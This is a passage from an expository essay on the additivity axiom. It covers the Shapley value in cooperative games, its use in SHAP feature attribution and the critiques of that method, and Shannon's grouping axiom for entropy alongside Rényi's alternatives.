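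That doesn't show that either way of arbitrating is fair, and Luce and Raiffa said they would use the Shapley value if they had to arbitrate, for lack of an explicit alternative. Shapley had proposed it for another purpose, to measure what the prospect of playing a game is worth to each player. If two games will be played separately, it is natural to add their values. But a characteristic function doesn't record whether they will be, since the two partnerships have the same one as the glove game with a bonus.

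### The same value without additivity

Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced additivity and the null-player axiom with strong monotonicity. Under this axiom, if a player adds at least as much to every group in one game as she does in another, her share in the first game must be at least as large. He proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry and efficiency, and published the result in 1985.

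The condition implies that a player who adds the same amounts in two games must get the same share in both. This determines the shares in the glove game without breaking the game into parts. In another game, any two players earn 12 and all three earn 24. Everyone's position is the same, so everyone gets 8. In that game r adds nothing when she is alone, 12 to either of the others, and 12 to the two of them together. She adds the same amounts in the glove game, so her share there must also be 8. By symmetry, l₁ and l₂ split the remaining 4 equally.

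Young's condition is obviously appealing because it ties a player's reward to what she contributes. But someone who thinks that r should get all 12 has the same reason to reject it as to reject additivity. In the imaginary game l₁ and l₂ can earn 12 without r, while in the glove game they can earn nothing without her. Her bargaining position is therefore much stronger in the glove game, even though her contributions are the same in both. Young gave people who already liked the Shapley value a better argument for it, but he did not answer Luce and Raiffa. His theorem does show that anyone who accepts strong monotonicity gains nothing by dropping additivity from the list, because additivity follows anyway.

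Another option is to keep additivity but apply it to fewer games. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the axioms determine a game's value even if they are applied only to games built by adding and subtracting its subgames, the games left when some players drop out. This addresses the complaint that additivity links unrelated games, but it doesn't help with the glove game, because the two partnerships are themselves subgames of it.

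### Rules that give a different answer

People who side with the core need a rule that picks one division, because the core may contain many or none. If any two of three players can earn 12, and all three together also earn 12, no division gives every pair the 12 it could earn by leaving. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, always selects exactly one division. For each group, the rule subtracts what the members could earn on their own from what they receive. It makes the smallest of these differences as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. When the core isn't empty, the nucleolus lies inside it, so in the glove game r gets 12.

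The nucleolus satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom, but it violates additivity. It gives r 12 in the glove game and 4 in the game with the bonus alone, so additivity would give her 16 in the combined game. She still gets only 12, and the left-glove owners get 6 each.

Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, found a different axiom that separates the two rules. They consider additivity a desirable technical property whose appeal as a principle of fairness is arguably weaker than that of the other axioms. They replace it with two conditions about manipulation:

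- Weak coalitional monotonicity: a group must not gain in total when its own earnings fall and every other group's stay the same.
- Reallocation-proofness: a group must not gain in total by shifting earnings around among its own subgroups, as long as its overall earnings stay the same and so does everything that outsiders add.

The Shapley value is again the only solution that satisfies these conditions together with efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom, except in games with two players. The nucleolus meets every condition except reallocation-proofness.

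The glove game shows how the nucleolus fails. Suppose that l₁ and l₂ sign a contract under which either must pay a fine of 12 for acting without the other, whether alone or with r. Then l₁ alone is worth −12, and r and l₁ together earn 12 − 12 = 0. The contract doesn't change what the left-glove owners earn together, what all three earn, or what r adds to any group. But the nucleolus now gives r 6 and the others 3 each, so the left-glove owners gain 6 in total from the contract. The Shapley value still gives r 8 and the others 2 each.

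Whether this counts against the nucleolus depends on what the rule is for. It seems right that a cartel should do better if the rule is meant to forecast bargaining, but if it is meant to reward contributions, it is worrying that two people can raise their shares by signing an agreement. According to Basteck and Huettner, the Shapley value guards against manipulation within the game, while the nucleolus guards against groups breaking away.

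Basteck and Huettner also had to adjust their axiom. A stronger version of reallocation-proofness also forbids groups to gain from manipulations that change what outsiders add to some groups. They proved that, given efficiency and symmetry, equal division is the only rule that satisfies this version (again setting aside two-player games). They judged this too restrictive and weakened the condition, arguing that a manipulation is more plausible if outsiders don't notice it. The reason is sensible, but they went looking for it after seeing what the stronger axiom implied.

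Core divisions have another drawback. With four or more players, any rule that always selects from the core will sometimes give a member of a group less when that group becomes more productive and nothing else changes. *Core and monotonic allocation methods* (1998) proves this, extending a result of Young's. With three players, infinitely many core rules avoid the problem, so the glove game is too small to show it.

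Other theorists have given up additivity for reasons unrelated to the core. Béal and colleagues propose a proportional Shapley value, which divides each Harsanyi dividend in proportion to what the group's members can earn alone. If one player can earn 1 alone, another can earn 3, and together they earn 8, the surplus is 4. The Shapley value splits it equally, for shares of 3 and 5, while the proportional version splits it one to three, for shares of 2 and 6. If we add a game in which each player earns 1 alone and the two earn 2 together, there is no new surplus, so additivity requires the shares to become 3 and 7. Under the proportional rule they become 3⅓ and 6⅔, because the players now earn 2 and 4 alone and the surplus is split one to two.

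Béal and colleagues keep a weaker form of additivity, which applies when the amounts the players could earn alone are in the same ratio in both games. Their main argument for the new rule comes from a model of farming in which peasants own different amounts of land. The proportional rule divides the harvest in proportion to landholdings, while the Shapley value gives a formula that they find much harder to interpret. This particular application helped to change the measure. But the rule can't be applied to the glove owners, since none of them can earn anything alone.

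### Whether additivity persuades people

The people in de Clippel and Rozen's experiment also divided the earnings from a version of the glove game with a bonus. The pairs still earned $40, but all three players together earned $70. Under the nucleolus, the key player would get none of the extra $30. In the version with the quiz, the average awards rose by $10.01 for the key player and by $10.15 and $9.84 for the others, almost exactly the $10 each that additivity implies if people would split a $30 bonus equally. Across the three versions of the experiment, only one of the nine average increases differed significantly from $10 (or $100 for the musicians).

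These people clearly rejected the axiom about null players. In a game with $60 to share, a player who added nothing to any group received $11.34 on average. De Clippel and Rozen found that a mixture of the Shapley value and an equal split described the average awards well, and in the quiz version the Shapley value had a weight of about 37%. Both rules are additive, and so is any fixed mixture of them.

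d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, got a different result when players could also earn something alone. Some of their games differed only in that every player could earn 5 more alone, with nothing changed for any larger group. By additivity, together with symmetry and efficiency, this should leave the division as it was. The 74 participants kept it the same in only 58% of comparisons, and d'Eon and Larson attribute most of that agreement to people who always split equally. Some of the changes may have been carelessness, since nobody divided an identical game twice. But in one set of games, two of the three players' shares shifted significantly, which carelessness alone would not explain.

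The earlier experiment had set everyone's earnings alone at zero, but d'Eon and Larson's participants gave those earnings the most weight. So the support for additivity may not extend beyond games like the glove game. The axiom that null players should get nothing had no more support than before, with only 11% of divisions following it.

Nizri and colleagues tested whether explanations based on the axioms can make a Shapley division seem fairer. They wrote a program that breaks any game into unanimity games, explains in words why each one's division is fair, and shows that these games add up to the original game and their shares to the original division. In their main experiment, 630 people each saw two of six games, along with the Shapley division and either one of several explanations or none. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the division was fair.

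Divisions with the full explanation scored 5.32 on average, significantly higher than those with no explanation, a general statement about the Shapley value, or a description of each player's largest contribution. Showing only the unanimity games, without the words, made no significant difference. The explanation scored lower on the three games that required some negative amounts, though the experiment didn't establish that these amounts caused the lower scores. One of the three was the glove game, and Nizri and colleagues proved that any way of splitting it into such easily explained pieces includes a negative one.

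The most informative comparison is with an explanation that split the games differently, so that each piece gave one group its original earnings and every other group nothing. In one piece of the glove game, for example, r and l₁ would earn 12 while all three together would earn nothing, and the Shapley division would be 2 for r, 2 for l₁ and −4 for l₂. These pieces also add up to the original game, and their shares add up to 8, 2 and 2, but people rated divisions explained this way as significantly less fair. Both explanations rely equally on additivity, so it seems to have persuaded people only when they could see that the division of each piece was fair.

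## Additivity in scoring the inputs of a predictive model

When a bank's model predicts that an applicant will default, she may want to know which of her details counted against her. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed using the Shapley value to answer such questions. Their tool, SHAP, treats a model's inputs as players and divides the output among them. Shapley's four axioms came with the formula. Because inputs can't bargain or threaten to leave as human players can, critics of SHAP have mostly needed different objections from the ones game theorists raised.

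### From players to inputs

A characteristic function has to state what each group of inputs is worth, and most models can't run on only some of their inputs. SHAP therefore uses averages. If the model f gives the output f(x) for an applicant whose inputs are x, a group S of inputs is worth

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ],

the average output over all applicants who share her values for the inputs in S. When S is empty, this is the average over everybody, and when S contains every input, it is f(x). By efficiency, her scores add up to the difference between the two. If the average predicted risk of default is 10% and hers is 25%, the scores of her income, her debts and so on must add up to 15 percentage points.

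The null-player axiom seems easier to accept for inputs than for people. Hiraki, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Axiomatic Alternative to SHAP for Feature Attribution*, point out that giving a small share to a person who adds nothing can be generous. De Clippel and Rozen's participants did this. But there is no reason to be generous to an input that doesn't affect the prediction.

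The axioms don't determine how to define the characteristic function. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the version above conditional and contrast it with an interventional one, which keeps the applicant's values for S and draws the other inputs independently of S. The two versions agree when the inputs are independent. Otherwise, the conditional version can give credit to an input that the model ignores, because that input carries information about one the model uses. The interventional version never does this, but it runs the model on combinations that don't occur in reality. In 2020 Slack and co-authors exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated against people in real data but not on the artificial combinations, so the scores made the models look fair.

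Integrated Gradients, another popular method, needs no characteristic function. It starts from a baseline input x′, such as an all-black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. The score of input j is

(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂ⱼf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

which is the part of the change in output along the line that comes from changing input j. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Researchers call this condition completeness, but it is efficiency under another name.

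Methods that satisfy completeness can still give different scores. An example is f(x) = x₁² × x₂, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients follows the straight line between them, where both inputs equal α, so x₁ gets the integral of 2α², which is 2/3, and x₂ gets the integral of α², which is 1/3. If SHAP uses the same baseline for missing inputs, the output is 0 with either input alone and 1 with both, so each gets 1/2. SHAP's characteristic function contains only the outputs at the four corners, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), whereas Integrated Gradients also depends on the outputs in between.

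### Two complaints about adding up

Kumar and colleagues object to additivity across games, saying that the sum of two games is not an especially meaningful idea. They quote the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who called the axiom "mathematically convenient". For models, though, sums are common. A random forest, for example, averages the outputs of many decision trees. The expected outputs average in the same way, so under additivity an input's score in the forest is the average of its scores in the trees. It is hard to see what would be wrong with that. Luce and Raiffa's worry that people might play a combined game differently from its parts doesn't apply here, because inputs don't make choices. Young also derived the same formula without assuming additivity.

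A better point in the same paper is that it is less clear how anyone can use the scores when the model isn't a sum of separate terms for each input. If f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d and the inputs are independent, the score of input j is βⱼ times the distance of xⱼ from its average, which is easy to interpret. When inputs interact, the score is an average of effects that may differ in size and even in sign.

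Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, raise a different objection, to efficiency. They ask why the importance of the inputs should add up to a total, especially when inputs interact. (They call this requirement "additivity", but the axiom they mean is efficiency.) Suppose an alarm sounds only when a heat sensor and a smoke sensor both trip. It may make no sense to ask what share of the alarm each sensor caused, but efficiency requires the shares to add up to one alarm, and symmetry then gives each sensor half.

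Hiraki and colleagues changed the axioms to save computing time, not because of a troubling case. An exact Shapley value for 30 inputs requires computing the worth of more than a billion groups of inputs. Their rule combines two simpler ones and needs only 62 groups: the empty group, the full group, each input alone, and each group that leaves out one input. Their characterisation keeps efficiency and the null-player axiom, weakens another condition that the Shapley value satisfies, and adds axioms that limit how many groups the rule may use. One of their main arguments for the rule is that its scores stay close to SHAP's.

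### An input that settles the output and scores zero

The best-known kind of counterexample to SHAP needs only two inputs. In a version that Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, discuss, each input is 0 or 1 and all four combinations are equally likely:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

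Suppose both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. Since x₁ = 1 guarantees this output whatever x₂ is, most people would say that x₁ explains it and x₂ is irrelevant.

SHAP gives the opposite answer. The average output is 0.75. Fixing x₁ makes it 1, fixing x₂ makes it 1.25, and fixing both makes it 1. If x₁ is fixed first, it adds 0.25, and if it is fixed second, it subtracts 0.25, so its average contribution, which is its score, is 0. If x₂ is fixed first, it adds 0.50, and if it is fixed second, it adds nothing, so its score is 0.25. The scores add up to 1 − 0.75, as efficiency requires. The null-player axiom doesn't require x₂ to score 0, because x₂ changes the expected output when x₁ is unknown. Létoffé and colleagues also give examples with continuous inputs and outputs, so the jumps in this small table don't cause the problem.

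Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula and change the characteristic function. A group of inputs is now worth 1 if fixing its values guarantees the output, and 0 if it doesn't. Here x₁ alone is worth 1, x₂ alone is worth 0, and the two together are worth 1, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. This is redescription, since all of Shapley's axioms still hold in the new game. But they also turn the verdict on the example into a general rule by adding a condition that an input scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant, meaning that it belongs to no minimal group that guarantees the output.

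The repair also gives up additivity across models, although the list of axioms doesn't show this. With SHAP, the game for a sum of two models is the sum of their games, so the scores add up too. This fails under the new characteristic function. When both inputs are 1, guaranteeing the output of x₁ + x₂ requires fixing both inputs, so each scores 1/2. Guaranteeing the output of −x₂ requires fixing only x₂, so the scores are 0 and 1. The sum of the two models is x₁, with scores of 1 and 0, but the separate scores add up to 1/2 and 3/2. Additivity across games still holds, but it no longer relates a forest's scores to those of its trees.

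The change can greatly affect which inputs rank highest. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top-ranked inputs under the two methods on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same ranking). The average was 0.84 for a decision tree that classified irises and 0.00 for a neural network that classified handwritten digits. They conclude that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated. This fits the digit result better than the iris result, though the iris data have only four inputs, so some overlap was bound to occur.

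A different repair, proposed by Frye and co-authors and described by Kumar and colleagues, gives up symmetry by averaging over only some orders of arrival, such as those in which causes come before their effects. If x₁ always arrives first, the scores in the example are 0.25 and 0, which fits the verdict, but someone has to know beforehand that x₁ should come first.

### Scores that need not add up

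Someone who thinks efficiency is the mistake can score each input by the expected output with it minus the expected output without it. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to choosing among such measures, calls this the counterfactual value. In the two-input example, removing x₂ changes nothing, so it scores 0. Removing x₁ raises the expected output from 1 to 1.25, so x₁ scores −0.25. The measure satisfies additivity, symmetry and the null-player axiom, and it gives a nonzero score only to x₁, the only input that matters. But it fails when a model has two identical inputs. Removing either one changes nothing, so both score 0 even if together they determine the output.

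The Banzhaf index, which comes from the study of voting power, averages what a player adds to each group she could join, giving equal weight to each group instead of each order of arrival. In the glove game, the owner of the right glove adds 0, 12, 12 and 12 to the four groups without her, so she gets 9. Each owner of a left glove gets 3. The total is 15, although there is only 12 to share. The total can also be too small. If the output is 1 when ten inputs are all present and 0 otherwise, each input scores 1/512, and the ten scores add up to about 0.02 instead of 1.

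Giving up efficiency in this way doesn't help with the two-input example. With only two players, the Banzhaf index and the Shapley value use the same weights, so x₁ still scores 0 and x₂ still scores 0.25.

The choice of characteristic function often matters more than the choice between these two formulas. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, objected that the all-or-nothing function ignores groups that almost guarantee the output. They gave a group more worth when fixing its inputs blocks more of the small changes that would alter the output. Their example has seven such changes: one affects inputs 1 and 2, four affect inputs 1 and 3, and two affect inputs 2 and 3. Fixing input 3 blocks six of them, fixing input 1 blocks five, and fixing input 2 blocks three. They computed both indices with this function.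 The Banzhaf version satisfies symmetry, additivity and the null-player axiom but not efficiency. On data about reoffending by convicts, the two versions often picked the same top inputs, but either could differ considerably from SHAP.

### Correlated inputs

Copies of an input cause problems for the Shapley value too. Suppose a model multiplies two independent inputs, A and B, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and both are 1. The average output is 0.25, and A and B score 0.375 each. Now add a third input, C, that always equals B. The model's predictions don't change, but formulas that Kumar and colleagues derive for conditional scores give A about 0.417, and B and C about 0.167 each. A's score has risen, and B and C together score less than B did alone. If B is a person's sex and C is a perfect proxy for it, two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same model depending on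 whether they included C as an input.

Verdinelli and Wasserman studied correlation across a whole population instead of for one person. They measure a group's worth by how much it reduces the average squared error in predicting an outcome Y. They compare the Shapley value with LOCO (short for "leave out covariates"), which is the increase in error when you refit the model without one input. Their four cases use the model

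Y = βX₁ + γX₂ + … + γX_d + noise,

and ask how important X₁ is. With a variance of 1 for each input, the answers are:

| Case | Coefficients | Inputs | LOCO | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | β ≠ 0, γ = 0 | Independent | β² | β² |
| 2 | β ≠ 0, γ = 0 | Identical | 0 | β²/d |
| 3 | β = 0, γ ≠ 0 | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | β = 0, γ ≠ 0 | Identical | 0 | (d − 1)²γ²/d |

LOCO and the Shapley value both work well when the inputs are independent. In Case 2, X₁ is the only input with a coefficient, but its LOCO score is zero and its Shapley value shrinks as the number of copies grows. In Case 4, X₁ has no coefficient but can still have a large Shapley value.

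Verdinelli and Wasserman give γ²d² for Case 4, but their definition yields the figure in the table. Because the inputs are identical, Y is (d − 1)γ times X₁ plus noise, and the inputs together explain a variance of (d − 1)²γ². The first input added explains all of this variance, and each input comes first in 1/d of the orderings, so each has a Shapley value of (d − 1)²γ²/d. With ten inputs and γ = 1, the Shapley value of X₁ is 8.1. The printed formula gives 100, which exceeds the total explained variance of 81.

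With the corrected figure, the verdicts on Cases 2 and 4 also contradict each other. If there are still ten inputs, with β = 9 in Case 2 and γ = 1 in Case 4, the two cases produce exactly the same data, because in both all ten inputs are identical and Y is 9 times X₁ plus noise. Yet the complaint is that 8.1 is too low in Case 2 and too high in Case 4.

To get rid of what they call correlation distortion, Verdinelli and Wasserman propose three new axioms:

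- Functional dependence: an input has zero importance exactly when the expected value of Y, given all the inputs, does not depend on it.
- Freedom from correlation: importance may depend on how the input varies and on how the others vary, but not on how they vary together.
- Linear agreement: in a linear model, the importance of an input is the square of its coefficient.

They admit that the third is debatable and say they could do without it. With identical inputs, linear agreement gives X₁ an importance of 81 in Case 2 and 0 in Case 4 for the same data. They answer that no data can reveal the importance of an input with perfect copies. This is reasonable, and the coefficients are well defined whenever the correlation is less than perfect.

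A decorrelated LOCO satisfies all three axioms. It is the LOCO an input would have if it were independent of the others, divided by the input's variance. Computing it requires predictions for combinations of inputs that hardly ever occur, such as very tall people who weigh very little. In a simulation where one input was roughly three times the square of another, the measure came out far too small. Verdinelli and Wasserman call the correction a "Faustian bargain", because removing the effect of correlation introduces other bias. They recommend a simpler rescaled LOCO, which gives the squared coefficient in linear models but generally violates their axiom about correlation.

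In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion reply that freedom from correlation isn't always desirable. The number of rooms in a house and its floor area carry much of the same information about its price. You should discount both if you want to know what each input contributes that the others don't, but you may not want to if you only want to know which inputs are useful for predicting prices. They therefore replace the three axioms with a single one they call minimal, which says that an input has zero importance exactly when it adds no information about Y once you know all the other inputs. They also assume that no input is an exact function of the others, which rules out the cases with identical inputs.

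The Shapley value violates even this axiom. In their example, Y depends on only one of two inputs, which have a correlation of 0.6. The other input explains 36% of the variance when it is added first and no further variance when it is added second, so its Shapley value is 18% of the total, while its LOCO score is zero.

The minimal axiom is close to Verdinelli and Wasserman's first axiom, but not equivalent to it. If the first input sets the average of Y and the second sets only how widely Y varies, the expected value of Y doesn't depend on the second input, but the distribution of Y does. Reyero Lobo and colleagues mostly exclude such cases by assuming that the noise doesn't depend on the inputs.

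The minimal axiom is also less neutral than its name suggests. An auditor who suspects a lender of redlining may want race to get a positive score even when the model uses only postcodes. Kumar and colleagues report that Adler and co-authors defend this kind of indirect influence as useful for detecting proxies. But the axiom requires a score of zero for race if postcode contains everything that race could add to the prediction.

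### Impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether scores can show what a model would do if one input changed a little, which users often want to know. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. This condition is different from Shapley's additivity across games.

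A simple case shows how the proof works. Suppose a model f has one input, with an actual value of 0 and a baseline of 1. Completeness requires the score to be f(0) − f(1). Between −0.1 and 0.1, model A's output rises with the input and model B's falls. Beyond 0.1 both models bend, so that each outputs 0 at 0 and −2 at 1. Both get a score of 2, so the score doesn't show whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the output. Adding inputs doesn't help, because the models' outputs needn't depend on them, and linearity then gives the original input the same score as before.

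The theorem has two conditions. First, the input must be able to vary around its actual value, and part of the baseline must lie outside the small range the user cares about. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave in either of the two ways nearby and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models don't. If both conditions hold, any test that uses only the scores to tell the two behaviours apart can do no better than a coin toss in the worst case. Its worst-case chance of recognising the first behaviour plus its worst-case chance of recognising the second is at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

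Worst cases might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. One of their families of models is f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Let the input be 1, and let the baseline have an average of 0 and an average square of 0.75. The slope at 1 is 2a − 1, and the score is a/4 − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. In experiments with neural networks trained on eight standard datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing at telling whether to raise or lower an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler methods based on how the model behaves near the actual input sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images they were no better than guessing.

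Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different result, about ranking correlated inputs. (They summarise the earlier theorem as showing that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both.) They want a ranking to have three properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives one input a higher score than another, the ranking puts that input first.
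- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: the ranking decides between every two inputs. This has nothing to do with scores adding up.

Suppose income and debt ratio are correlated, and income has the higher score in models from some training runs while debt ratio has the higher score in models from others. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it puts income first for every model, so it isn't faithful to the models in which debt ratio has the higher score.

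The proof is short because it relies heavily on its assumption, so it matters how often that assumption holds. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%. A lender who retrains a model on the same data with a different random seed might therefore have to give a refused applicant a different main reason. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores over 25 or more models and accepting ties, which gives up completeness.

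This theorem doesn't use any of Shapley's axioms, so revising them wouldn't avoid it. Caraker and colleagues say their result is not a criticism of SHAP, which correctly computes the Shapley values for each model. It is also debatable whether stability is a fair demand, because if two models rely on different inputs, accurate accounts of them should differ.

### Whether the fault lies in the question

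Defenders of axiomatic scores can say something similar about most of these examples. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that asking which of two conflicting methods is correct usually makes no sense, because it amounts to asking which axioms you prefer. They want researchers to report the characteristic function, the baseline and the other choices behind their scores. Naudot and colleagues likewise recommend choosing a measure to suit the question.

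This is a good reply to the two-input example. SHAP's characteristic function measures how learning each value moves the expected output from 0.75 to 1. Learning x₁ moves it up by 0.25 in one order and down by 0.25 in the other, so zero is a fair score for x₁. To find which input guarantees the output, you can keep the same axioms and use the other characteristic function, which gives 1 and 0.

But accepting this reply means giving up much of what made the axioms attractive. Shapley's theorem singles out one formula, though people often cite it as if it singled out one way of scoring inputs. For the same model and the same inputs, the axioms are compatible with scores of either 0 and 0.25 or 1 and 0. Choosing between them requires some other basis, and Létoffé and colleagues relied largely on their verdicts on examples like this one.

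The reply also assumes that users know what a score measures. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who, in a study of clinical trials, took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. But in the two-input example, the input that determines the output has a score of exactly zero. Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding what you want to know and then testing it directly, for instance by running the model many times with different values of the input. This requires no axioms about sharing, but users still have to decide how far to move the input and what to hold fixed.

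## The grouping axiom for entropy

Critics of SHAP relied on small examples in which its scores looked wrong. Rényi, Havrda and Charvát, and Tsallis all departed from the grouping axiom for entropy, but none did so because a particular list of probabilities had received an unacceptable score. Disputes about particular cases came later, among ecologists and people who use entropy to infer unknown probabilities.

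### Shannon's three conditions

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted to measure the uncertainty in a list of probabilities with a function H(p₁, …, pₙ) that meets three conditions:

1. Continuity: H is a continuous function of the probabilities.
2. Monotonicity: when all n outcomes are equally likely, H increases with n.
3. Grouping: if you break a choice down into successive choices, the original H is the sum of the separate values of H, each weighted by the probability that you get to make that choice.

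His example of grouping has three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. You could pick among them in one go. Or you could toss a fair coin, take the first outcome if it lands heads, and otherwise pick between the other two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The final probabilities are the same, so Shannon required that

H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ × H(2/3, 1/3).

The ½ is there because you make the second choice only half the time.

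Shannon proved that the three conditions leave only one family of functions,

H = −K × (p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ),

where the positive constant K sets the unit. With K = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1. The left side of the example is then ½ × 1 + ⅓ × 1.585 + ⅙ × 2.585 = 1.459 bits. The right side is 1 + ½ × 0.918, which is also 1.459.

The proof starts with equally likely outcomes. Let A(n) be the entropy of n of them. Picking one of eight is the same as making three successive choices between two, so by grouping A(8) = 3 × A(2), and in general A(sᵐ) = m × A(s). The proof then compares A(3) with A(2) by using powers of 3 and 2 that are close together. For instance, 3¹² (531,441) lies between 2¹⁹ (524,288) and 2²⁰ (1,048,576). By the second condition, 12 × A(3) lies between 19 × A(2) and 20 × A(2), so A(3) is between 1.583 and 1.667 times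 A(2). Higher powers narrow the range to a single number, log₂ 3, or about 1.585. A(n) is therefore proportional to log n.

For unequal probabilities, Shannon used grouping in reverse. Roll a fair die, and sort its faces into groups of three, two and one. Finding out which group came up is a choice with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Finding out which face came up is then a choice among three, two or one equally likely faces. So

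log₂ 6 = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + ½ log₂ 3 + ⅓ log₂ 2 + ⅙ log₂ 1,

which again gives 1.459. The same trick works whenever the probabilities are fractions, and continuity takes care of the rest.

Shannon wrote that the theorem and its assumptions were "in no way necessary" for his theory, and that he included the theorem mainly to make his definitions more plausible. He wrote that their real justification would lie in their consequences. One consequence is a limit on how short codes can be. If you write the three outcomes as 0, 10 and 11, a message takes 1.5 binary digits per outcome on average. Coding the outcomes in pairs can reduce this to 1.486. Shannon proved that with long enough blocks you can get as close as you like to the entropy, 1.459, but never below it. Someone who rejects the grouping axiom still has that reason to use his formula.

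### Adding independent sources is a weaker demand

Grouping implies that the entropies of independent sources add. Two fair coins, for example, have an entropy of 2 bits, because the second toss has an entropy of 1 bit however the first one lands. But additivity for independent sources doesn't imply grouping. In Shannon's example you make the second choice only after tails, so a rule about independent sources doesn't apply.

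The Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi drew this distinction in 1961. Addition for independent sources is "much weaker" than grouping, wrote Rényi, in *On Measures of Entropy and Information*, and he gave a whole family of measures that satisfy it:

H_α = log₂(p₁^α + … + pₙ^α) / (1 − α).

The order α can be any positive number except 1, and the formula approaches Shannon's as α approaches 1. At order 2, the example has an entropy of −log₂(1/4 + 1/9 + 1/36) = 1.363, but the grouping axiom would require 1 + ½ × 0.848 = 1.424.

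Shannon entropy can also be derived without assuming grouping, much as Young derived the Shapley value without additivity. Csiszár (2008), in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures*, considers a theorem by Aczél, Forte and Ng the most intuitively appealing. They assume that entropy doesn't change when the probabilities are reordered or an impossible outcome is added, and that the entropies of independent sources add up. They also assume subadditivity, which means that the entropy of any two sources together is never more than the sum of their separate entropies. Only Shannon entropy, the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, and weighted sums of the two satisfy all four conditions. If entropy must also vary continuously for two outcomes, only Shannon entropy remains.

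Rényi's measures fail the fourth condition, except at orders 0 and 1. Suppose two trains each have a 20% chance of being late but are never late on the same day. At order 2, each train has an entropy of 0.556, for a total of 1.113, but the pair has an entropy of 1.184. Your uncertainty about the pair would apparently exceed the sum of your uncertainties about each train, even though you know they are never late together. Someone might well reject the measure because of this odd result.

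### Rényi's different average

Shannon's formula averages the surprise of the outcomes, weighted by probability, where an outcome with probability p has surprise log₂(1/p). In the example, the three surprises are 1, 1.585 and 2.585 bits, and their weighted average is 1.459 bits.

Rényi asked what would happen if you changed the kind of average. You can transform some numbers, average the results, and then undo the transformation. The geometric mean does this with logarithms. Rényi used an exponential function. At order 2, it turns a surprise of x into 2⁻ˣ, which is the outcome's probability. The average of the probabilities is ½ × ½ + ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅙ × ⅙ = 0.389, and undoing the transformation gives 1.363.

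The same change explains why grouping fails. In the coin example, heads gives a total of 1 bit, and tails gives 1.848 bits, 1 for the toss and 0.848 for the second choice. Grouping requires the ordinary average of these totals, which is 1.424, but Rényi's average is 1.363.

No counterexample prompted this change. Rényi first proved a characterisation theorem for Shannon entropy in which one postulate used the ordinary mean, and then asked what would result from using another mean. He argued that the results could be called entropies because they satisfy the same postulates apart from the mean, and because Shannon's is the limiting case. He also mentioned that someone using measures of information to prove limit theorems in probability can choose whichever order is easiest to handle. According to *Stochastics*, a history of Hungarian work in the field, he always preferred new problems to ones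 that others had already studied extensively.

People only later found problems for which Rényi's entropies are the right measure. Csiszár lists some of them, including random search, cryptography, and codes in which the penalty for a word grows exponentially with its length. In that last case, Shannon's formula is still correct for average length, but the user is concerned with the average penalty.

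### Grouping with squared weights

Havrda and Charvát (1967), two mathematicians in Prague, kept a grouping rule but changed its weights. In *Quantification Method of Classification Processes*, they wanted to measure classifications, which divide a set into classes whose shares add up to 1 but don't have to be probabilities. If you split a class with share μ into smaller classes, the measure of the classification rises by μ^α times the measure of the split. At order α = 1, this is Shannon's rule. At order 2, the weight is the square of the share.

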